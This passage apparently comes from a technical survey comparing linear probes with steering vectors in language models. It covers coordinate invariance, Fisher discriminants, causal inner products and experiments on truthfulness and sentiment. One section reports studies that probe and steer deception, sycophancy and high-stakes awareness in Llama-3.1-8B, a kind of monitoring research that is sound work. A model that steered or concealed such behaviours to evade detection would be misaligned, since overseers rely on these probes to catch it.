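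Mathematicians call the space of displacements the primal space and the space of linear functions on it the dual space. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting dual vectors into nonzero primal ones gives consistent results in every coordinate system. For example, suppose a rule converts the probe $(1, 0)$ into the displacement $(1, 0)$, and we then replace the second coordinate $h_2$ with $h_1 + h_2$. The probe still depends only on the first coordinate, so its weights are still $(1, 0)$ and the rule must again return $(1, 0)$. But the original displacement is $(1, 1)$ in the new coordinates. Similar changes of coordinates rule out every other nonzero answer.

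Choosing an inner product resolves the ambiguity by matching each probe to a displacement perpendicular to its hyperplane. Yao and colleagues show that this match is consistent only under changes of coordinates that preserve lengths, such as rotations. Uniform rescaling preserves the direction but not the length, since doubling every activation doubles a displacement and halves a probe's weights. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by their cosine therefore assumes that angles are meaningful, and adding the probe's raw weights to an activation assumes that lengths are too. Some methods address the assumption about length explicitly. For example, Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making a model's answers more truthful, normalizes the chosen direction and scales it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. The size of the push then adapts to any uniform rescaling,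 but its direction still depends on the choice of inner product.

A trained network comes with one particular set of coordinates, so its angles and lengths are facts about it. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that these facts belong to one training run until someone shows they are stable across runs. Some parts of a transformer also allow a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output. An attention head computes inner products between "query" and "key" vectors, so multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves a standard head's output unchanged. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It can delete different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, where researchers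 usually probe and steer.

A probe's training also depends on the coordinates. For the earlier pair of examples, $(2, 1)$ with a positive label and $(-2, -1)$ with a negative one, the max-margin direction is $(2, 1)$. If we double the second coordinate before training, the examples move to $\pm(2, 2)$ and the max-margin weights are $(1, 1)$. In the original coordinates that probe computes $h_1 + 2h_2$, so its weights are $(1, 2)$, about 37 degrees from $(2, 1)$. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues identifies a unique direction because gradient descent uses the ordinary inner product. Yao and colleagues make the same point about the usual penalty on large weights, which is consistent under rotations but not under general changes of coordinates.

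The difference also matters when researchers move directions between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits a forward linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and a reverse map from B's to A's. It transfers a steering vector from A to B by multiplying it by the forward map, and a probe by multiplying it by the transpose of the reverse map. The probe uses the reverse map because it scores A-like activations, so B's activations must first be mapped into A's space.

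### Good detectors subtract noise

Even if everyone agrees on the coordinates, the best detector of a concept generally doesn't point from one class to the other. Suppose the two classes have mean activations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, with mean difference $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary within a class. The Fisher discriminant is

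$$w = \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu .$$

Among all linear scores, Fisher's linear discriminant has the largest gap between the class averages relative to the spread within each class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC.

Let the mean difference be $(1, 0)$, and let both coordinates have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. But it is useful in combination with the first. Within a class, the two coordinates rise and fall together, so the second reveals most of the random variation in the first, and a probe can subtract it. We get

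$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu \ \propto\ (1, -0.9).$$

The score $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$ has the same gap of 1 between the classes as $h_1$, but its variance within each class is only 0.19. For Gaussian classes, the AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap} / (\sqrt2 \times \text{standard deviation}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.76 for $h_1$ alone.

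Now suppose that the later layers read the sum $h_1 + h_2$. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises this sum by 1. A push of length 1 along the probe direction raises it by

$$\frac{1 - 0.9}{\sqrt{1 + 0.81}} \approx 0.07 .$$

The weight of $-0.9$ makes the probe accurate, but it also makes the push fail, because the push lowers $h_2$ almost as much as it raises $h_1$. If the later layers read $0.8\,h_1 + h_2$ instead, a push along the probe direction moves the readout by about 0.07 in the wrong direction, while a push along the mean difference moves it by 0.8 in the right direction.

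Unlike the probe direction, the mean difference is guaranteed to steer a linear readout in the right direction whenever that readout is already higher, on average, for examples with the concept. If the later layers read $r \cdot h$ for some fixed vector $r$, adding $\Delta\mu$ changes the readout by $r \cdot \mu_1 - r \cdot \mu_0$, which is the gap between its averages for the two classes. Another direction may still raise the readout more for a push of the same size. In the example, a unit push along $(1, 1)$ raises the sum by 1.41, although a probe with those weights would have an AUROC of only 0.64.

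With fewer examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so practical methods usually replace it with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$ turns from the Fisher discriminant towards the mean difference. Directions between the two are a compromise between decoding and steering. The table gives the results for the example.

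| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Change in $h_1 + h_2$ per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | $(1, -0.90)$ | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | $(1, -0.82)$ | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 1 | $(1, -0.45)$ | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 10 | $(1, -0.08)$ | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Limit of large $\lambda$ (mean difference) | $(1, 0)$ | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Emneby, Yocum and Allen saw the same trade-off when they penalized large weights in their probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses the same one-parameter family to compare probing and steering in language models, and steering also worked better there with directions closer to the mean difference.

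### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before today's language models existed. They often train linear classifiers to predict from brain recordings what a person is seeing or doing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that large classifier weights can be badly misleading about which brain regions are involved. They imagine a surgeon who uses the weights to decide where to cut and removes the wrong tissue.

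In the simplest example, one channel records a signal plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$. The two weights are equally large, even though the second channel contains no signal. In another example, the better classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

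Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal from the recordings. They contrast it with a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single filter $w$ and data with total covariance $\Sigma_h$, the corresponding pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}.$$

Suppose we know only the filter's score for each example and want to reconstruct all the channels by multiplying that score by one fixed vector. With centred data, the pattern $a$ is the vector that minimises the squared error. It therefore describes how the whole recording typically changes when the score rises by one unit.

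For the Fisher discriminant, this calculation gives back the mean difference. In the correlated example with equally common classes, the total covariance is $\Sigma$ with 0.25 added to the top left entry to account for the spread between the class means. Multiplying it by $(1, -0.9)$ gives $(0.44, 0)$, which is parallel to the mean difference $(1, 0)$. One could therefore skip the probe and compute the pattern directly from the class averages.

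The conversion also behaves correctly under a change of coordinates. The covariance becomes $A \Sigma_h A^\top$, so the converted probe becomes

$$A \Sigma_h A^\top A^{-\top} w = A\,(\Sigma_h w),$$

which is how a displacement should change. This doesn't contradict the proposition of Yao and colleagues, because the covariance supplies the inner product that the probe's weights lack.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The weights of an unregularized logistic classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with that pattern. Regularization brought the weights closer to the true pattern, with correlations of 0.65 or 0.76 depending on the type of penalty, but the patterns recovered from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit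 Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings and interprets only the size of each entry, since factors such as correlated sources can affect the sign.

A pattern still describes correlations, so if two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one includes channels that record only the other, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. Mean differences in language models have the same problem. If passages about Christmas usually mention December, their mean difference from other passages contains part of any "December" direction, and adding that difference to the model's activations will push the model towards both topics.

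Haufe and colleagues also discuss experiments in which researchers control brain activity with light and observe the effect on behaviour. They argue that these experiments require a model of how behaviour depends on the activity, not of how the activity depends on the stimulus. Steering is an experiment of this kind. The pattern shows how activations change with the concept, but not how those changes affect later layers.

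The distinction also affects ablation, because the formula $h - (u \cdot h)u$ uses $u$ both as a probe that measures a component and as a displacement that removes it. In the correlated example, ablating the Fisher direction $(1, -0.9)$ leaves enough information for a newly fitted probe to reach an AUROC of about 0.63. Ablating the mean difference $(1, 0)$ leaves only the second coordinate, on which no probe can do better than chance.

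### Park and colleagues' theorems for the last layer

Park and colleagues connect probes and steering vectors mathematically for a language model's last activation. Like Jiang and colleagues, they specify each concept $W$ by counterfactual pairs of tokens. Again, $f(x)$ is the activation of context $x$ and $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. Two concepts are causally separable if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Gender and English-versus-French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not, because no word is both French and Russian.

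Park and colleagues give the subspace notion of linear representation two precise definitions, one for words and one for contexts. In the unembedding space, a direction $u_W$ represents the concept if it is the shared direction of the counterfactual differences. This is the condition that Jiang and colleagues call "linearly encoded". In the activation space, a direction $v_W$ represents the concept if it is the shared direction of the differences in activation between pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts in each pair must differ in the probability of the concept but not in the probability of any causally separable concept.

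The first theorem connects $u_W$ to measurement. By the earlier formula for log-odds, any context and any counterfactual pair satisfy

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)} = \alpha\, u_W \cdot f(x), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the pair but not on the context. So $u_W$ is a linear probe, but for a particular quantity, namely the model's own preference between two next words. A probe trained on labelled text may differ. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men. An ordinary probe for French could learn to use signs of gender, while $u_W$ would not include them.

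The second theorem connects $v_W$ to intervention. Adding a positive multiple of $v_W$ to the last activation raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" and leaves the probability of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. This works because $v_W$ satisfies

$$v_W \cdot u_W > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_W \cdot u_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. If there are enough such concepts for their directions, together with $u_W$, to form a basis of the whole space, these conditions determine $v_W$ up to its length.

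Four words in two dimensions show how the probe and the steering vector can differ:

$$\text{king} = (0,0), \quad \text{queen} = (1,0), \quad \text{roi} = (1,1), \quad \text{reine} = (2,1).$$

The gender direction is $u_W = (1, 0)$ and the language direction is $u_Z = (1, 1)$. Adding $u_W$ to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 1. Adding $v_W = (1, -1)$ instead has the same effect on gender and none on language. Unlike the Fisher discriminant in the correlated example, the probe's weight vector $u_W$ does steer its own concept, since $u_W \cdot u_W$ is always positive, but it also changes another concept.

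### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one that makes the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Write it as $\langle u, u' \rangle_C = u^\top M u'$ for a symmetric, positive definite matrix $M$. Their unification theorem proves that $M$ then converts one representation of a concept into the other, up to length:

$$v_W = M u_W .$$

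In the four-word example, the matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$ does this. It maps the gender probe $(1, 0)$ to the steering vector $(1, -1)$, and the language probe $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, which changes language but not gender.

Training doesn't determine $M$ through the loss. If we replace every $g(y)$ by $Ag(y)$ and every $f(x)$ by $A^{-\top}f(x)$, all the next-token probabilities stay the same, and so does the loss. To estimate $M$, Park and colleagues add an assumption about vocabulary. For a word drawn uniformly at random from the model's vocabulary, its value along $v_W$ should be uncorrelated with its value along $v_Z$ whenever $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about its gender. (In ordinary text the two may well be correlated, which is why they sample from the vocabulary.) With this assumption and a full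 basis of mutually separable concepts, the covariance of the unembedding vectors determines $M$ up to $d$ free scale factors. Setting them all to 1 gives

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}, \qquad v_W = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1} u_W .$$

This formula resembles the Fisher discriminant but converts in the opposite direction. The Fisher discriminant multiplies a displacement by the inverse covariance of activations to get a probe, while Park and colleagues multiply a probe by the inverse covariance of unembedding vectors to get a displacement. Their conversion and Haufe's both stay consistent when the coordinates change, but Haufe's depends on which activations occur in the data, and theirs depends on how the unembedding vectors of the output words are arranged. Neither proof implies that the two conversions give the same result.

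Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical. They estimated each concept's direction from its counterfactual pairs, leaving out the pair being tested. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with this direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, such as "bus" and "seats". The French–Spanish direction also distinguished the activations of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not.

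The steering experiment used prompts that the model would normally continue with "king", such as "Long live the". Adding the converted male–female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" nearly unchanged. At sufficient strength, the vector made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the", but it made "woman" the most likely after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". This result fits the theorem, which covers log-odds within counterfactual pairs, not which word is most likely overall.

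The assumptions are demanding. A full basis for LLaMA-2's last layer requires 4,096 concepts, far more than anyone has tested. Each word in a pair must be a single token, which excludes "princess", and the male–female direction is estimated from 11 pairs. Park and colleagues leave activations before the last layer for future work. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word is an animal.

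### The objection from random vectors

Using $\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}$ as the inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors (transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions) and then taking ordinary dot products. Park and colleagues found that most pairs among their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular after whitening, and took this as support for the theory.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this evidence is weak because whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. The post repeats experiments from Park, Choe and colleagues' later work, and the same geometry appears both when the categories are made of random, unrelated objects and when random numbers replace the trained unembedding matrix. The directions for joy and sadness also come out perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

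The post explains that this happens because whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. The predicted relations then hold for any invented set of categories. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random vectors are still nearly perpendicular, with cosines of about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Finding nearly perpendicular vectors is therefore informative only if their cosines are clearly closer to zero than those of random vectors.

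This objection seems right about orthogonality, and it applies to the steering results as well as the plots of angles. The effect of a converted steering vector on another concept is $v_W \cdot u_Z = \langle u_W, u_Z \rangle_C$, so if nearly all directions are perpendicular after whitening, steering will have small side effects on nearly all other concepts, including meaningless ones. The unchanged log-odds of "King" against "king" are therefore partly what we should expect by default. This is useful for someone who only wants a clean intervention, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned which concepts are causally separable.

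The objection doesn't refute the theorems, because their conclusions follow whenever the concepts and the inner product meet the assumptions. Nor does it explain away the alignment of counterfactual pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with the alignment of 100,000 random word pairs. When they compared concepts with each other, verb forms had sizeable inner products with other verb forms, and languages with other languages, which random directions wouldn't explain.

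### When the two directions coincide

The Fisher discriminant is parallel to the mean difference exactly when $\Delta\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying by $\Sigma$ changes its length but not its direction. This is always true if activations vary equally in all directions within each class. It can also be true with strong correlations. If the mean difference in the correlated example were $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, the best probe would also be $(1, 1)$. Removing the correlations is not enough to make the directions match. With uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and 4 and a mean difference of $(1, 1)$, the best probe is $(1, \tfrac14)$, about 31 degrees away. Whitening by the within-class covariance makes the probe and the mean difference parallel in the new coordinates, but a researcher who steers there must convert the vector back to the original coordinates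 as a displacement.

At the last layer, the probe $u_W$ and the steering vector $v_W$ coincide if the ordinary dot product is already a causal inner product, so that the unembedding directions of separable concepts are perpendicular without whitening. Park and colleagues found that this was roughly true of LLaMA-2 but not of Gemma-2B. They suggest that initialization or an implicit regularizing effect of training might explain the LLaMA-2 result. Jiang and colleagues' theorem on joint training provides such a mechanism. The loss doesn't determine the inner product, but gradient descent from suitable starting vectors does, and it makes the token differences parallel to the activation differences. However, they measured only weak alignment in LLaMA-2, which suggests the mechanism has little effect in practice, at least for ordinary sentences.

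Even if the two directions agree, they may not steer the model. In the earlier two-cloud example, both point along $(0, 1)$, and pushing in that direction doesn't change the answer. For a linear readout $r \cdot h$, adding a vector $v$ to $h$ increases the output if and only if $r \cdot v$ is positive. When the later layers are nonlinear, the gradient of the output replaces $r$ for small pushes, and it generally varies between inputs. A fixed vector must then have a positive inner product with the gradient at every relevant input, and even then larger pushes may fail.

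Some recent methods let the conversion depend on the input. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that the geometry of activations should reflect how the model uses them to produce behaviour. They derive a method called dual steering, which starts from a linear probe, and prove that it changes the target concept optimally while minimizing changes to others. Information geometry measures a small push $v$ by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. For the softmax formula, this change, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

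$$\tfrac12\, v^\top C(x)\, v,$$

where $C(x)$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current predictions. If $C(x)$ is invertible, the small push that raises the score $u \cdot f$ most for a given change in the predictions is proportional to $C(x)^{-1}u$. Because $C(x)$ depends on the context, this vector does too, whereas the vector $\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}u$ is the same everywhere.

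Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, study models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Their probes predict a future physical quantity, such as an object's height after a planned movement, so the probe's weights depend on the plan. They prove that suitable representations with such linear probes exist, but note that probing alone does not determine how an intervention changes the distribution of actions. To derive a steering direction, they have to assume a particular mathematical form for the robot's policy. Even then, the direction generally depends on the robot's current state, because the same change in movement can raise an object in one position and knock it over in another.

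## Does the direction that detects a concept best also steer it best?

When researchers take several directions for one concept from the same model, the best detector is rarely the best steering vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) says that earlier studies, taken together, suggest that logistic probes detect a concept best and mean differences steer it best. The experiments support the general claim that the best detector and the best steering vector differ more than they support this specific rule. Sometimes the mean difference is the better detector, sometimes a direction between the probe and the mean difference steers best, and in one study no direction steered reliably.

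### The first comparisons and the problem of step size

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model answered held-out questions. Their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". Shifting along the probe directions raised the score from 30.5% to 34.8%. Shifting along the difference between the mean outputs for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%, and shifting along random directions raised it to 31.2%.

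The mean differences also changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text more, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.27, against 0.06 for the probe directions. For small pushes, this divergence grows with the square of the strength, so by this measure the mean-difference push was about twice as strong. If the gains grow in proportion to strength, correcting for this cuts the mean difference's advantage from 2.7 times to about 1.3 times. But the correction is rough, and Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, so pushing harder along the probe directions apparently didn't help.

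In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a larger gap. They computed directions from simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and added them to the activations of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Their score is 0 if adding the direction has no effect and 1 if the model then labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean difference from the city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic probe 0.13, even though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. When they steered the larger model from true to false, the probe did better for three of the five training sets.

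The way Marks and Tegmark set the strength puts the probe at a disadvantage. They scaled each push so that it moved the average false statement to the score of the average true one, as measured by the probe itself. For a probe with unit direction $\hat w$, the push then has length

$$\hat w \cdot \Delta\mu = \|\Delta\mu\| \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the probe and the mean difference $\Delta\mu$. The mean difference gets its full length, and every other direction gets a shorter push. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along $\Delta\mu$. A probe at 45 degrees would then have 71% of the mean difference's effect at equal length, but only 50% with this scaling.

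*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) avoids choosing a steering strength by reflecting each activation across a plane perpendicular to the probe direction. The activation's distance from the plane then determines how far it moves. The mean difference direction again influenced the output most. This supports the ranking, although reflection still moves activations by different amounts for different directions.

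Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical argument for steering with the mean difference. They consider an idealized case in which every example with the concept equals its counterpart without it plus the same vector $v^*$. The mean difference is then exactly $v^*$, while a classifier may only approximate its direction. Suppose the examples without the concept lie at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and their counterparts with it lie at $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Adding the mean difference, $(1,0)$, turns each example without the concept into its counterpart. The max-margin classifier's direction is $(1,-1)$, 45 degrees away. The argument is correct but assumes most of what is in dispute, because if a concept always shifts activations by the same vector, adding that vector must reproduce the concept. Real pairs differ by varying amounts and in varying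 directions.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker dealt with step size more systematically in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model and concept, they computed 14 directions, consisting of the mean difference and 13 members of the family

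$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

As before, this direction approaches the mean difference as $\lambda$ grows. Gemma's activations are far larger than LLaMA's, so the researchers express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

They defined the side effect of a push as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without it, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they measured the side effect of a moderate push along the mean difference and compared every other direction at that same level, so that no direction could win merely by disturbing neutral text more.

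The truthfulness test measured how much steering widened the gap in log-probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. The sentiment test used the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" as the prompt, and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible".

The best value of $\lambda$ for detection differed from the best value for steering in all six combinations of model and concept. Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the mean difference when their side effects were equal.

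A linear approximation explains much of this loss. If only the part of the push along the mean difference matters, then the steering effect $S$ satisfies

$$\frac{S(w_\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}} \cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu),$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ are the strengths that use up the budget. Directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the budget allowed pushes along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. For truthfulness at $\lambda = \tau$, the formula predicts 33% of the mean difference's effect in Qwen, where the measured value was 25%. It predicts 33% in Gemma too, but the measured value there was 64%.

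The same cosines show how much the choice of scaling matters. Under Marks and Tegmark's method, a probe direction at such an angle to the mean difference would get a push less than half as long as the mean difference gets. If both pushes are instead scaled to have the same side effect, the probe direction gets a stronger push than the mean difference but still steers truthfulness less well.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probing directions were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had almost no effect. This is strong evidence for these models and concepts, but the 60 combinations are far from independent because neighbouring layers of a model resemble each other. The test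 also covers only the position of the best directions, not the size of the gap between them. At some middle layers, a direction between the two ends steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference did. At layer 16 of LLaMA, for example, it was 27% better.

This experiment computes its probes from a formula instead of training them, so the percentages may not apply to trained logistic probes, whose directions can differ.

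### Sentiment and the choice of texts

The best probe steered sentiment about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect. But directions between the two steered it 27% to 56% better than the mean difference on held-out reviews, so the best probe was not the best steering direction for sentiment either.

Much of this arose because the probes read the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran a control that used the same text for both. The table gives the effect of the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect when both have the same side effect.

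| Concept | Model | Best AUROC, original texts | Steering at $\lambda=\tau$, original texts | Steering at $\lambda=\tau$, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

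With matched texts, sentiment behaved more like truthfulness. The advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma, and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. But the fall to 22% in LLaMA overstates the change, because LLaMA's best sentiment probe had moved to $\lambda = 32\tau$, close to the best steering directions at $100\tau$ to $316\tau$.

For truthfulness in Gemma, following the rule and replacing the probe with the mean difference would have made the steering worse. A direction among the best probes steered 30% better than the mean difference, whose effect had fallen to about a third when an instruction was removed from the steering prompt to match the texts. The best steering directions, at $3\tau$ to $10\tau$, still differed from the best probes.

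The gap was also small for a third concept, "unknown", which covers trivia questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts. The researchers steered the models towards "unknown" and measured the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know". Steering along the mean difference raised this share by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while steering along the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18.

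### Moving directions to another model

Probes and steering vectors also behave differently when researchers transfer them between models using the separate maps described earlier. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels and tested transfer across all six ordered pairs of models for both concepts.

The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. Probes transferred into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC with the correct map, but at most 17% with the steering map.

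These results only suggest that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. A probe can lose a third of its separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, and keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by separation, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than the steering vectors in 9 cases, compared with 11 by AUROC. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

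### When the mean difference is the better detector

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma-2 models. Each method had 144 labelled examples per concept. The test set included misleading passages that used a related word in a different sense. The mean difference was among the best detectors, so training a probe for reading, as the rule advises, gained little here. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the probe and the mean difference detected equally well in *AxBench* but steered differently.

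Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains a single vector to both detect and steer a concept. It was competitive at both tasks, so one direction can sometimes do both well. Prompting the model steered it better than any of the vectors did.

Bajwa and Poesio tested the rule in Llama-3.1-8B for deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They trained logistic probes and computed mean differences on the same examples, then tested both on different kinds of text. To measure steering, they gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, pushed the transcript's activations along each direction, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. A score of 1 means the push changed the answer by as much as the average gap in answers between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

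For high-stakes awareness, the direction that detected the concept best did not steer it best. A logistic probe was the best detector in real conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the mean difference. At the highest steering strength, the same probe had a steering score of 0.32, against 1.34 for the mean difference.

The evidence is weaker for deception. The logistic probe had the highest AUROC over both test sets combined (0.722), but the mean difference had the highest on one of them (0.992). On that set, the mean difference also steered better than the probe, although its steering score never exceeded 0.05. Steering with the probe moved the answer in the wrong direction.

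The pattern reversed for sycophancy. A mean difference taken at the last token detected it best in arguments about arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.879, but a logistic probe that had learned which tokens to attend to steered it best, with a score of 0.77. The ordinary logistic probe barely changed the answer, so the reversal doesn't show that logistic regression is generally better for steering.

Whether this is a reversal depends on how steering is measured. Bajwa and Poesio also let the steered model write replies and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate their sycophancy from 1 to 10. At a medium steering strength, the mean difference raised the rating on arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4. No other direction changed it much, so the rule holds by this measure. But the replies also became much less coherent, and each rating is an average over only 24 replies.

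### An average of probes that steered well

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) can look like a counterexample to using the mean difference for steering. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt with one instruction, such as to answer in JSON, and a user message with the opposite instruction. The model usually followed the user message. On the four conflicts used for steering, it followed the system prompt in only 13.2% of usable responses.

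In one study, researchers trained a logistic probe for each of four conflicts to predict which side the model would obey, then averaged the four probe directions. Adding this average at layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt to 53.0%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised compliance to only 15.6% and also caused refusals and repetition.

The name of this second direction, "IID mass-mean", is misleading. "Mass-mean" is another name for the mean difference, but the "IID" version multiplies the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix, which makes it a regularized Fisher discriminant. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference. Their result is therefore further evidence that the best detector can steer badly, but it doesn't show whether the mean difference would have steered better than the average of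 the probes.

The experiment does show that probe directions can be useful for steering. At a slightly lower strength, steering with each of the four probes alone gave compliance rates of 11% to 26%, while steering with their average gave 39.5%. One possible explanation is that each probe combines a shared direction with a part specific to its own conflict. If the specific parts are perpendicular to one another and equally long, averaging the four probes keeps the shared direction and halves the length of the specific part. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covered only one model.

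### Directions that detect but don't steer

Both halves of the rule assume that some direction steers the concept. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that steers whether a model's reasoning is on the right track. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles step by step. In one puzzle, the model must reach 425 from the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Starting with $10 \times 50 = 500$ allows the solution $500 - 75$, but starting with $6 \times 75 = 450$ leads to a dead end.

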